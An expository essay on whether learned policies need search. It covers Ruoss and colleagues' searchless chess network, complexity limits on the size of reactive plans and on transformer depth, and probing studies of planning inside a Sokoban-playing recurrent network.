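Search also gave only limited help in unfamiliar situations. When Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on a few Pac-Man mazes and tested them on different ones, search with a perfect simulator improved scores somewhat, but they levelled off well below the score of an agent trained directly on the new mazes. This suggests that to plan well in unfamiliar situations, an agent needs evaluations that are accurate there as well as a good model. Hamrick and colleagues add that their tasks were mostly predictable and fully visible, and that many popular test environments may not require sophisticated reasoning.

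### Chess with and without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to train a network to play chess well without explicit search, which people had long assumed the game demands. They had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, evaluate every legal move in about 530 million positions from 10 million human games, giving it 50 milliseconds per move. On the resulting 15.3 billion examples, they trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimate for a given position and move. To play, the program runs the network on each legal move and chooses the one with the highest prediction.

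The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, where a solution counted only if every move was right. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data, so the network was not a lookup table of the kind Block imagined.

But the lack of search was a noticeable disadvantage against other chess programs. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included versions of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero with and without search. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method.

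| Program | Without search, priors only | Without search, values only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 (400 simulations) |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 (400 simulations) |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | – | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | – | – | 2711 |

Search added 693 points to AlphaZero's priors and 566 to Leela's. By the usual formula, a player with a 566-point advantage should score about 96%. Part of the gain comes from very shallow look-ahead. A program that uses only a value network of this type must rate the position after each legal move, so it already looks one move ahead. That version of AlphaZero is 215 points stronger than the priors alone, although the two also use different outputs of the network. The remaining 478 points require deeper search. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) mentions,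 in its background on games, a similar "stark gap" between AlphaGo's raw network and the same network with search.

Ruoss and colleagues' network finished 412 points behind Stockfish, the engine it had learned from. They conclude that a network can hold a good approximation of Stockfish's search, but that perfect imitation is still out of reach, and they don't know whether larger networks would close the gap. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the network, because it received only the current position, not the history of the game, and so couldn't detect when a position was about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw.

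The network also had a weakness that planners don't usually have. When many moves were winning, it rated them all close to 100% and sometimes switched between different ways to win without completing any. To prevent this in games on Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever the network and Stockfish agreed that all five were almost certain to win. The program that earned the grandmaster rating therefore occasionally used a search engine to finish its games, which is an odd exception in a demonstration of chess without search. It probably made little difference to the quality of the program's play before that point.

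Evaluating the training positions also took a lot of computation, equivalent to running one copy of Stockfish for 8,864 days. Stockfish ran a full search in each of 530 million positions, so the network would have to play at least that many moves before it saved any searching, even if training and running it took no computation.

Later and better-designed networks may get more from their training. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by members of the Leela project, describes networks adapted to chess. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that such networks, at a similar size to theirs, play better with less computation. The 412-point gap is therefore specific to one network and one engine, and doesn't measure the value of search in general.

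*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) tested one trained network against one opponent and changed only the amount of search. The network scored 0.318, or about 32% of the available points, with 200 visits per move and 0.748 with 1,600. By the usual formula, eight times the search added about 320 Elo points.

Much of the benefit of search comes early, in the sense that the hundredth simulation adds less than the tenth. But a rough comparison suggests that, in chess, each doubling of search still added a lot of strength well after the first few hundred positions. Going from one simulation to 400 takes between eight and nine doublings, so search gave AlphaZero and Leela roughly 65 to 80 points per doubling over their priors. Going from 200 to 1,600 visits takes three doublings, which added about 107 points each. The programs and opponents differ, so these figures don't show that returns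 per doubling increase.

The comment therefore holds up well for Atari and for most of Hamrick and colleagues' tasks, but badly for chess and Go. Its claim about the exchange rate is better supported. Jones's networks had at most eight layers, so in Hex, at least, a network did not need to be very deep to absorb the benefits of search. Ruoss and colleagues found something similar when they compared smaller chess networks with the same number of parameters. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32.

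Even so, exchange rates measure playing strength, so they don't resolve Garfinkel's doubt, which was about whether a network without search would be planning, not whether it could play well. A network could match the strength of a search by learning to look ahead internally or by learning excellent rules of thumb, and its rating wouldn't show which it had learned.

### How much to search while training

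With a fixed training budget, more search per move isn't always better. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained AlphaZero on 9×9 Go with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 simulations per move, under total budgets of 200 to 800 million simulated positions. Learning was most efficient with about 8 per move. With a budget of 200 million, a program that uses 64 simulations per move can make only about 3 million moves, while one that uses 8 can make 25 million and update its network far more often. Even at the best setting, AlphaZero did substantially worse than KLENT, the method the paper proposes. The experiment covers only one small board, and AlphaZero's original 800 simulations per move suited a much larger budget.

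A search that makes the current move stronger may therefore be a poor use of compute for training the next version of the network. For this reason, *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* tests a search's effect on the current move separately from its effect on the next model's strength. After trying several ways to search some moves less than others, the project settled on the same visit limit for every recorded move, raised in stages as training proceeds.

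When playing time is limited, a network that is slightly better but takes twice as long to run halves the number of positions a search can examine. *PureTD* (2026) presents a backgammon program that doesn't search when it plays, and compares the strength and speed of networks of several sizes. It recommends that anyone building a complete engine choose the network size and the amount of search together, to get the strongest play within a fixed time.

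When a game keeps running while the agent thinks, the best amount of search can also change from moment to moment. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) trains a separate policy to decide how long an AlphaZero-style search should run in real-time environments, including a version of Pac-Man. This is close to Russell and Subramanian's problem of choosing among decision procedures under a deadline, except that the choice is learned rather than calculated. The resulting agent contains a policy that responds to the situation by deciding whether to plan and for how long.

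## How large a policy without search would have to be

Training can replace much of a program's search in Hex and chess, and in principle a large enough lookup table could replace all of it. Sokoban gives an idea of how large such a table would be. In this puzzle, the player has to get every box onto a target and can push boxes but not pull them.

Take an open board of 8 by 8 squares with four identical boxes. The boxes can stand on the 64 squares in 635,376 ways, and each of these leaves 60 squares for the player. For one arrangement of targets, the number of positions is therefore

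635,376 × 60 = 38,122,560

Storing one of four moves takes two bits, so a table for this layout would take about 9.5 megabytes, which any phone could hold. But the four targets can be arranged in 635,376 ways, and a table for all of them would take about 6 terabytes. Varying the walls adds far more layouts, since each square may or may not be a wall.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 1.29 million parameters on 900,000 levels of this size, each with four boxes and its own walls. Walls reduce the number of positions in a level, to 712,530 if 30 squares are open. If every training level had 30 open squares, a table for all of them would take about 160 gigabytes. The network's parameters take about 5 megabytes at 32 bits each, and unlike the table, the network can solve levels it wasn't trained on.

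The network must therefore exploit regularities. One is that a box in a corner can never move again, so if no corner is a target, every position with a box in a corner is lost. On the open board, this rule covers 8,864,460 positions, about 23% of the total, and a table would need a separate entry for each.

But the network's small size doesn't show that it searches. A search program is compact because a few rules generate all the futures it examines, but a collection of rules of thumb can be compact too. (Researchers who have looked inside such networks have found plans, but they disagree about whether the networks search for them.)

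### Ginsberg's count and the fruitcake problem

Size was also the main issue in the dispute between Schoppers and Ginsberg over universal plans, which store a reaction for every situation a robot might meet. Ginsberg argued that the memory these plans need would usually grow exponentially with the number of sensors.

His argument compares the number of possible plans with the number of small circuits. A robot with n on-off sensors can receive 2ⁿ different combinations of readings. If it has *a* actions and can take any combination of them at once, there are

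(2^a)^(2ⁿ)

universal plans. Ginsberg then considered circuits built from gates with two inputs and one output. There are 16 types of gate, and g gates can form at most

16^g · (g + n)^(2g + a)

circuits. When g is small, there are far fewer circuits than plans, so most plans have no circuit of that size. Suppose there is just one action, and the circuit only has to decide whether to take it. The two numbers are then equal at about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors and about 20 million gates for 30 sensors. Each additional sensor nearly doubles the size of a typical plan.

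Ginsberg assumed that every combination of readings can occur and that the readings are enough to determine the right action. He also noticed that his argument seems to apply to planners too, because a computer running a planner is itself a collection of gates. If most functions from readings to actions need an enormous circuit, a small planner can't compute them either. Ginsberg answered that people can work out what to do, and that a machine might do the same if its environment is predictable. But in a predictable environment, the right function is not a typical one, and a reactive agent might exploit the same regularities as the planner.

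Chapman (1989) made a similar objection in *Penguins Can Make Cake*. He pointed out that the same counting argument would prove vision impossible, since the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. He also noted that Ginsberg's universal plans had no memory, and that a little memory can make a circuit much smaller.

Ginsberg's example of a hard problem was stacking nine labelled blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can start in more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements, and a universal plan needs a response for each. Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that copies any stack it is shown. He demonstrated it on a problem with 45 blocks and 45! ≈ 10⁵⁶ configurations, and its central circuit had only 152 gates.

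Blockhead uses a few movable markers that point to places in the scene. It puts one marker on the bottom block of the stack to be copied and another on a block with the same letter. It moves any blocks on top of the second block to the table, one at a time. It then puts that block in place, moves the first marker up by one, and repeats. It never records what it removes or where the other blocks are, so the same few steps work in every configuration.

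The 152 gates do not include the visual system, which read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation rather than from an image. Ginsberg had already complained that Nilsson solved the fruitcake problem only by adding sensors designed for it. Chapman's markers are less open to this complaint, because nearly all of the operations on them would be useful in other tasks. Chapman called Blockhead a trivial system for a trivial problem, which is fair, but the system shows that a policy need not be huge even when the number of situations is.

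Schoppers's own plans were also much smaller than the number of states suggests. *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers 1994) reports that a world of N blocks has roughly N^N states, but that his universal plans for it grew only in proportion to N³. He attributed this to variables, which let one rule about "the block on top" apply to any block.

### Small, fast and complete

These examples show that some planning problems have small policies, but Jonsson and Bäckström proved in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996) that others almost certainly don't. In their setting, a state is a list of facts, each true or false. An action has preconditions and makes certain facts true or false. A universal plan may choose only actions whose preconditions hold.

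A universal plan is *complete* if following it leads to the goal from every state where the goal is reachable. It is *fast* if the time needed to choose an action is polynomial in the size of the problem description, meaning bounded by a fixed power of that size, such as its cube. It is *small* if the storage it needs is polynomial too. The theorem concerns one specific family of planning problems, with one problem for each whole number n. If every problem in the family has a universal plan that is small, fast and complete, then the *polynomial hierarchy* collapses to its second level. This hierarchy is a sequence of classes of increasingly hard problems, and most complexity theorists believe that every level contains problems the level below doesn't.

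The proof turns logic puzzles into planning problems. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and solving it means making each of the n variables true or false so that every clause is satisfied. In the planning problem, one kind of action permanently sets a variable to true or false, and another marks a clause as satisfied once one of its variables has a suitable value. The initial state determines which clauses are in the puzzle, and the goal is to mark them all. Because the settings are permanent, a complete universal plan would have to set the variables correctly at the first attempt whenever a solution exists. No solution takes more than 8n³ + 2n actions, so following a small and fast universal plan would quickly show whether the puzzle was solvable. That would give small circuits for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions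 are easy to check, and Karp and Lipton had already proved that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse.

Dropping either limit removes the difficulty. Without the limit on size, a designer can use a decision tree that tests one fact at a time and stores the right action for every state. Without the limit on speed, a small planner can find a shortest plan at every step and take the first action in it. These two agents are larger versions of the table-reader and the planner from the corridor.

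The planner needs to find *shortest* plans. Suppose the goal is to switch on one lamp, and a second, irrelevant lamp is already on. A planner that accepts longer plans might plan to switch off the second lamp and then switch on the first. After switching off the second lamp, it plans again, and might then plan to switch that lamp back on before switching on the first. It could repeat this forever, even though each plan would have worked if completed.

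The theorem therefore limits planners too. A planner can be small and complete, but it must sometimes be slow if the hierarchy doesn't collapse. The theorem applies equally to a fast program that uses rules of thumb and one that runs a short search, since neither can be small and complete for every problem in the family. A reactive agent would need an enormous amount of storage to succeed in every case.

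The problems in the family are otherwise quite simple. Their actions have at most two preconditions and never make a fact false, and their shortest solutions are of moderate length. Using variables, as Schoppers does, doesn't avoid the result, because it applies to any stored mechanism of polynomial size. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, a later paper, states the general conclusion that reactive plans cannot always be "compact, efficient and correct".

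Jonsson and Bäckström compare their theorem with Bart Selman's 1994 theorem about stacking blocks. Selman showed that, for some goal, no small and fast universal plan always produces the shortest solution, unless every problem in NP has small circuits. Blockhead doesn't contradict this, because it doesn't try to find the shortest solution. It takes any block with the right letter, even if that block is buried and another with the same letter is free.

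Jonsson and Bäckström warned against reading their result too negatively. Whenever a planner can find shortest plans in polynomial time, a small and fast universal plan exists, since the robot can run that planner at every step. They expected many other useful problems to have such plans too, and thought these could be much better than classical planning in a rapidly changing world.

### When even poor policies must be large

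Even a policy that only does reasonably well, without reaching the goal every time, can't always be small. Allender, Arora and colleagues proved this in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (2002). They studied Markov decision processes with a compact description, in which a state has many components and the next value of each depends on the action and a limited number of other components. The reward is a weighted sum of the components.

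Earlier work had shown that computing the best policy from such a description is hard. But a small policy might still have existed, just as a valid three-colouring of a map is short to write down even when it is hard to find. In that case, a long enough training process might have found the policy.

Allender and colleagues showed that, under a standard assumption, some compactly described decision processes have no compact policy that comes close to optimal. The assumption is that some problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory has no circuits of polynomial size. If so, there is a family of compactly described decision processes such that, for any two polynomials p and q, there are infinitely many sizes n at which no circuit of size p(n) computes a policy that earns more than 1/q(n) of the best possible reward. If p(n) = n⁵ and q(n) = n², for instance, there are infinitely many sizes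 above 1,000 at which no circuit of n⁵ gates can earn even a millionth of the optimum. Under a stronger assumption, the shortfall can be exponential.

In the proof, a verifier, which is a program with modest computing power, asks random questions of a prover with unlimited computing power, then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. The agent plays the prover. Its actions are the prover's answers, the state of the decision process is the verifier's internal state, and the agent gets a reward if the verifier accepts. For every problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, there is a verifier that a good enough prover can convince of true claims but hardly ever of false ones. If a small circuit could do the prover's job even moderately well, small circuits could solve all of these problems, which contradicts the assumption.

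Small circuits can represent practically any standard form of policy, including neural networks of moderate size, so no amount of training would produce a good small policy for these processes. Allender and colleagues add that one can choose the underlying problem so that every small policy does very badly on very many inputs. But they constructed these processes for the proof, and the proof gives no reason to think that ordinary control tasks resemble them.

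*On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2024) proves that, in a broad class of decision processes, a small circuit of fixed depth can predict the next state and reward, but a circuit of fixed depth needs exponential size to compute the best achievable value of each action. An agent of limited depth could therefore store a model of the world much more easily than the action values. A deeper circuit, however, might be able to compute those values with far fewer gates.

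### What a fixed number of layers can compute

The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, so it limits how many calculations can build on one another. Neural networks have a similar limit. Garfinkel appealed to it when he doubted that AlphaGo's network could plan in a single pass.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) made the limit precise for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer processes all the symbols of its input in parallel, one layer after another. The theorem assumes that the network stores each number in a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the number of input symbols. Under this assumption, a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can reproduce what the network computes in one pass. Each gate in the circuit counts how many of its inputs are on and compares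 the count with a threshold. The problems such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰.

In a shell game, a ball is under one of five cups, and someone swaps the cups two at a time. Following the ball one swap at a time takes 1,000 steps for 1,000 swaps. A parallel machine can instead work out the combined effect of each neighbouring pair of swaps, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes only ten rounds for 1,000 swaps, but the number of rounds still grows with the length of the game. The game is among the hardest problems in NC¹, the class for circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Most researchers believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. If they do, no transformer of fixed depth that meets Merrill and Sabharwal's assumption can follow the ball through games of every length in a single pass.

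Merrill and Sabharwal also list harder problems, including systems of linear equations and satisfiability, the logic puzzles in Jonsson and Bäckström's proof. Most of their examples depend on unproved assumptions, such as that TC⁰ differs from P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. They state no such assumption for planning in general. A circuit in their version of TC⁰ can be simulated with very little memory, and some problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory provably need more. Planning in general is at least as hard as any of those problems, so these circuits cannot solve it.

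The result applies to inputs that grow without limit, so a transformer may still solve short versions of these problems. It also concerns exact solutions, although some of the limits extend to approximate ones. Eight rounds of pairing, one for each layer Garfinkel attributed to AlphaGo's network, would be enough for 256 swaps, so the number of layers isn't simply a limit on how many moves ahead a network can follow. But swaps are unusually easy to combine, because the result is always a rearrangement of five cups. Chess moves are much harder to combine, because a move's effect depends on the rest of the position and on the opponent's reply.

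### Writing down intermediate steps

The limit applies to one pass, so it no longer holds if the network can write something down, read it, and run again. In the shell game, the network could write the ball's position after each swap, so each pass would only have to apply one swap to the last position written. Researchers call this *chain of thought* when a language model does it in text.

But the number of written steps has to grow with the problem. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) explains that a constant number of them doesn't take a transformer beyond TC⁰. If the network writes three symbols from an alphabet of ten, it can write only 1,000 different sequences. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and use the answer from the one the network would have written, without becoming deeper as the input grows.

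Longer chains add power. According to *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, taking a number of steps proportional to log n adds only a little. Taking a number proportional to n is enough to solve every problem that a machine with fixed memory can solve in one reading of the input, including the shell game. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports Merrill and Sabharwal's result that transformers with polynomially many steps can solve exactly the problems in P. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that transformers can simulate any computer program if the number of steps is unlimited. According to *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026), even slightly more steps allow a transformer to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

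Written steps allow calculations to build on one another, but they don't remove the difficulty that Jonsson and Bäckström found. If P differs from NP, polynomially many steps are still not enough to solve every satisfiability puzzle, and so not enough to act correctly in all of their planning problems.

A network can also run the same layers repeatedly without writing any text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such loops can do any deterministic computation that chain of thought can, with as many repetitions as chain of thought has steps. The Sokoban network runs three layers three times before each move, which gives it nine layers of sequential computation. Because it carries its internal state over to the next move, it can work out more over a whole level than its depth allows before a single move.

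A network that uses many steps before it acts is no longer reactive, but it isn't necessarily planning. In the shell game, the steps only record where the ball is. A benefit from written steps also doesn't prove that the network lacked depth. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which a language model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when it had to answer without written steps. A lack of sequential steps would explain the drop, but the problems were short, and the theorems set no limit on short problems.

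### Ordinary tasks and approximate success

The theorems settle little about a particular task such as Sokoban. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) notes that the puzzle is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Under Allender and colleagues' assumption, no family of small circuits can determine whether each Sokoban level is solvable as the boards get larger. But this doesn't give the size needed for 8 by 8 boards, where a network of 1.29 million parameters might be far larger than necessary or far too small to solve every level.

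The size needed also depends on which levels the agent has to solve. A complete universal plan must succeed from every state where success is possible, including states the agent would never reach, whereas a trained network only needs to do well in the situations it usually meets. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network did this without explicit search, which worst-case theorems don't rule out.

*Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) distinguishes plans that give an action for every situation from plans that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. Ginsberg thought he, Chapman and Schoppers all accepted this distinction. An agent using the second kind of plan can be small if it has another way to handle the remaining situations, such as a planner. Otherwise, its designer has to accept that it will sometimes fail. The failure rate depends on the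 task, and the size theorems provide no way to estimate it for ordinary tasks.

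## Planning inside networks trained to play Sokoban and chess

Neither a network's size nor its playing strength shows whether it plans, so some researchers have looked inside trained networks for signs that they compute possible futures, as a planner would have to. Most of the evidence comes from one type of network that plays Sokoban and another that plays chess, neither of which runs a separate search program when it chooses a move.

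### A Sokoban network with no planner built in

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, designed the Sokoban network, which they called a DRC. Its memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Each layer updates a square's numbers using those of the square itself and its neighbours, a rough summary of the whole board, and the current picture of the game. The standard version runs its three layers three times before each move:

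sₜ = f(f(f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ), xₜ), xₜ)

Here f is one run through the three layers, xₜ is the encoded picture of the board, and sₜ is the memory that carries over to the next move after the computation for move t.

The network has no built-in component for simulating moves or comparing plans. Its training was *model-free*, meaning that it never had to predict the next state. The agent gained 10 points for solving a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and received a small penalty for every step. The training algorithm made moves more likely if they led to more reward than the network had estimated, and less likely if they led to less. A network trained this way could still learn to predict states if doing so helped it earn reward.

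After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of test levels. Three networks with some built-in planning structure, such as a tree of simulated moves, solved 84%, 57% and 56%. But a large network of a type common in image recognition solved 96%, so a high score on these levels is weak evidence of planning.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, asking whether it would make sense to deny that a network plans if it reproduced a planning process almost perfectly. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from limited data and benefit from extra time, and their DRC network did all three. When they trained it on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for a smaller version with one layer that ran once per move. The larger network was trained on levels with four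 boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

Researchers tested the effect of extra time by keeping the DRC agent still for up to ten steps at the start of each level while its network kept computing. The agent then solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels. Its parameters did not change, so it meets Garfinkel's thinking-time criterion.

However, the robot that averages its distance estimates also meets this criterion, without considering any futures. Bush and colleagues raised the same doubt about the DRC, whose behaviour might come from complicated rules of thumb. The DRC was also less thorough than an explicit search. A deeper version solved 80% of the hardest levels in under 48 minutes of computing, while a tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% but took 10 hours.

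### What a look inside can establish

Finding a plan inside an agent doesn't show that the agent searches, as the five-square corridor illustrates. A researcher could use a probe to read "right" for every square in the agent with the five-entry table, so its whole future route is present in its memory. If the researcher overwrote the entry for square 4 with "left", the agent would turn back when it reached that square, so it uses this information. But it doesn't compare alternatives, as the simulating program does when it computes totals for sequences that start left and sequences that start right. Changing those totals would change the simulating program's move.

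The table-reader therefore has a plan as Taufeeque and colleagues define it, a sequence of future actions. They reserve *search* for a process that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best. They call a plan *causally represented* if a simple model can read it from the network's activations and if changing those activations changes the plan accordingly.

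| Method | What researchers do | What a positive result can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking steps | Let the network compute for longer before it acts | Further computation improves its decisions |
| Probing | Train a simple classifier to read future moves from activations | The information is present |
| Intervention | Change, replace or remove activations and observe the next moves | The network uses the information |
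| Testing two live options | Disturb information about one option and measure the other's probability | Information about both affects the choice |
| Tracing the circuit | Follow how the network's weights build and alter a plan | How candidates arise and how one displaces another |

A Sokoban network is in one respect a more interesting case than the corridor table, because it has to produce a route through an unfamiliar level while it runs, whereas the table's route was ready before the agent started. If the network has a plan for such a level, it must have computed that plan, but it could have done so by searching or by applying rules that extend a single promising route.

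### Forcing the agent to take a longer route

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC and counted it as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Under this definition, an agent must predict consequences somehow but doesn't need the explicit world model usually required of a planner.

One kind of probe was trained to predict whether the player would later step onto a given square and, if so, from which direction. Another was trained to predict whether a box would later leave the square and, if so, which way the player would push it. Each probe output "up", "down", "left", "right" or "never". Its only input was the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square, and it had 160 parameters, too few to compute much. These probes did far better than probes given the board directly, so the network had already computed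 much of the answer. Drawn on a board, their predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, although some had gaps.

Bush and colleagues then used the probes to change the plan. A linear probe has a vector w_k for each possible answer k, and multiplies it by the activations g to score that answer. Adding the vector to the activations,

g′ = g + w_k

therefore makes the network represent that answer more strongly. They built levels with a short and a long route, which the network normally solved by the short one. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction where the long route began. An intervention succeeded only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route.

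The researchers used 200 levels in which the player had two routes and 200 in which a box had two. They made each set by rotating and reflecting 25 original designs. For comparison, they also added random vectors of similar size.

| Layer changed | Player takes long route: probe vectors | Player takes long route: random vectors | Box takes long route: probe vectors | Box takes long route: random vectors |
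|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors sometimes worked well. Their success rates for the player's route had standard deviations of 33 to 38 points, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can send the agent the other way. Even so, the probe vectors did much better than the random ones in most rows, and they also changed the rest of the represented plan to match the new route. This is good evidence for Bush and colleagues' third condition, that plans influence actions.

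The evidence that the network evaluates plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples. In one, the probes showed a direct route for a box, then a longer one after the direct route turned out to be blocked. In another, the network changed which target each box was heading for. Bush and colleagues also saw several paths grow at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets, and concluded that the network was doing something like a parallel bidirectional search.

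To find out when these representations appeared, Bush and colleagues saved the network after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The network began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could read its plans well. This correlation doesn't prove that the plans cause the benefit, but it fits with how the plans change during the extra time. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the network ran its layers 15 more times and its plan became steadily more accurate.

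### Plans on ordinary levels

Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on hard levels from a standard collection instead of specially built ones. After the first five steps, their probe for box movements predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. The median solution in the easier training set is 30 steps long, so these plans can extend further than a typical training game.

They changed the plan more precisely than Bush and colleagues. If h is the network's activations and p the probe's vector for the desired direction, the new activations are

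h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h · p)

This raises the probe's score for that direction to a chosen level α, and does nothing if the score is already higher. For example, if the score is 10 and α is 30, it adds enough of the vector to raise the score by 20.

Interventions on the box plan changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many failed because they called for a push that would obviously ruin the level, such as by trapping a box against a wall. The success rate was 82.5% when a case counted as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without an obvious trap. Interventions on the player's path worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% on the more generous measure.

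The figures for the player's path look inconsistent with Bush and colleagues' figure of 90% or more. One likely reason is that on ordinary levels the player's movements follow mostly from the plan for the boxes. In the specially built levels, the player first had to walk a long way without touching a box, so its own path mattered more.

When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, it usually worked out a better one and followed it. The network may have kept evaluating its plans. But the researchers changed only one square at a time and left the old plan intact on the others, so the network may instead have restored the old plan from the rest of its memory.

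### Walking in circles to gain time

Making the agent stay still for six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, but making it wait more than 16 steps lowered the rate slightly. A later paper from the same group reports the 4.7% gain for ten repetitions of the first observation. Six steps add 18 runs of the network's three layers, or 54 layers of sequential computation.

The extra computation seems to help mainly by preventing premature pushes. In levels that the network solved only with thinking steps, without them it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could make the level impossible to finish. After six thinking steps it usually avoided this mistake. Levels that needed more thinking steps also tended to have longer solutions.

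When no experimenter held it still, the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though training penalized each step by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this *pacing* gave the network more time to compute before a move it couldn't take back.

They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, and most began within the first five steps. On hard levels, plans at the start of a cycle were worse than usual. They scored 51%, where 100% is a perfect match with what the agent later did, compared with 68% at the same point in other games. The plans then improved by 0.96 points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 outside them.

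Two interventions support the explanation more directly. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent made the same moves afterward for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. If the cycle had served some purpose on the board, removing it should have changed more of the later moves.

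Taufeeque and colleagues also trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The lower the penalty for waiting, the more often they waited instead of walking in circles, while the total time spent on cycles and waiting stayed about the same. These networks solved between 60% and 70% of medium levels. Some cycles were probably accidents, but the experiments are strong evidence that most gave the network more time to compute. The network had learned to control, in a simple way, how long it thought, although nobody had given it a separate action for thinking.

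### Whether the Sokoban network searches

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search in their sense. They saw it replace one plan with another, but found no sign that it held several at once. They also trained a probe to look for a value attached to each plan and found none. The benefit of thinking didn't correlate with how many positions the route-finding algorithm A* had to examine to solve a level.

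Bush and colleagues had interpreted similar pictures as a bidirectional search. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since a path can grow from both ends without competing against another complete path. It is also about evidence, since failing to find a value with one kind of probe doesn't show that the network has none, and a network could search in a very different order from A*.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced how the network builds its plans, which made the question easier to answer. Each of the network's three layers has 32 *channels*, and each channel holds one number per square. Many channels have a simple meaning. A high number in a "box down" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will move down. The researchers called 59 of the 96 channels *path channels* because they represent the routes of the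 boxes and the player.

Clearing the information that the Sokoban network's path channels carried over from the previous step cut its success rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%. Some path channels mainly hold moves for the next ten steps, and others hold later moves. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

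The plan starts as short segments next to the boxes and targets. The connections between path channels then extend each segment, forward from a box or backward from a target. If "box right" is active on one square, these connections activate it on the next square to the right. They therefore encode where a push would leave the box, as a world model must. The connections that turn a path are weaker, so paths tend to go straight until blocked. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers that stop paths from passing through them. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore say the network has learned parts of a model of how the game works.

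The same connections can remove a path. On one 20-by-20 level, a path growing backward from the target reached a junction, continued upward, turned right and hit a wall. The wall produced a negative number, which spread back along the path and weakened it. Another route from the junction then became stronger and connected with the path growing from the box. When the researchers forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the network kept the first route, and its plan went through the wall.

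They call this a form of *backtracking*, in which a search abandons a failed branch and returns to an earlier choice. A conventional program records the choices it has yet to try. In the DRC, the alternatives remain as weak activity on the board and can recover when the dominant path fades. Across 512 levels, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for places where a plan faded beside a negative number. Reversing the sign of that number stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. The mechanism seems common, but the network also drops paths in other ways.

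When two routes conflict, connections between their channels make each suppress the other, so a slightly stronger route soon takes over. On a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, then one disappeared. Without the suppressing connections, both remained. The earlier study had not found alternatives represented simultaneously in this way.

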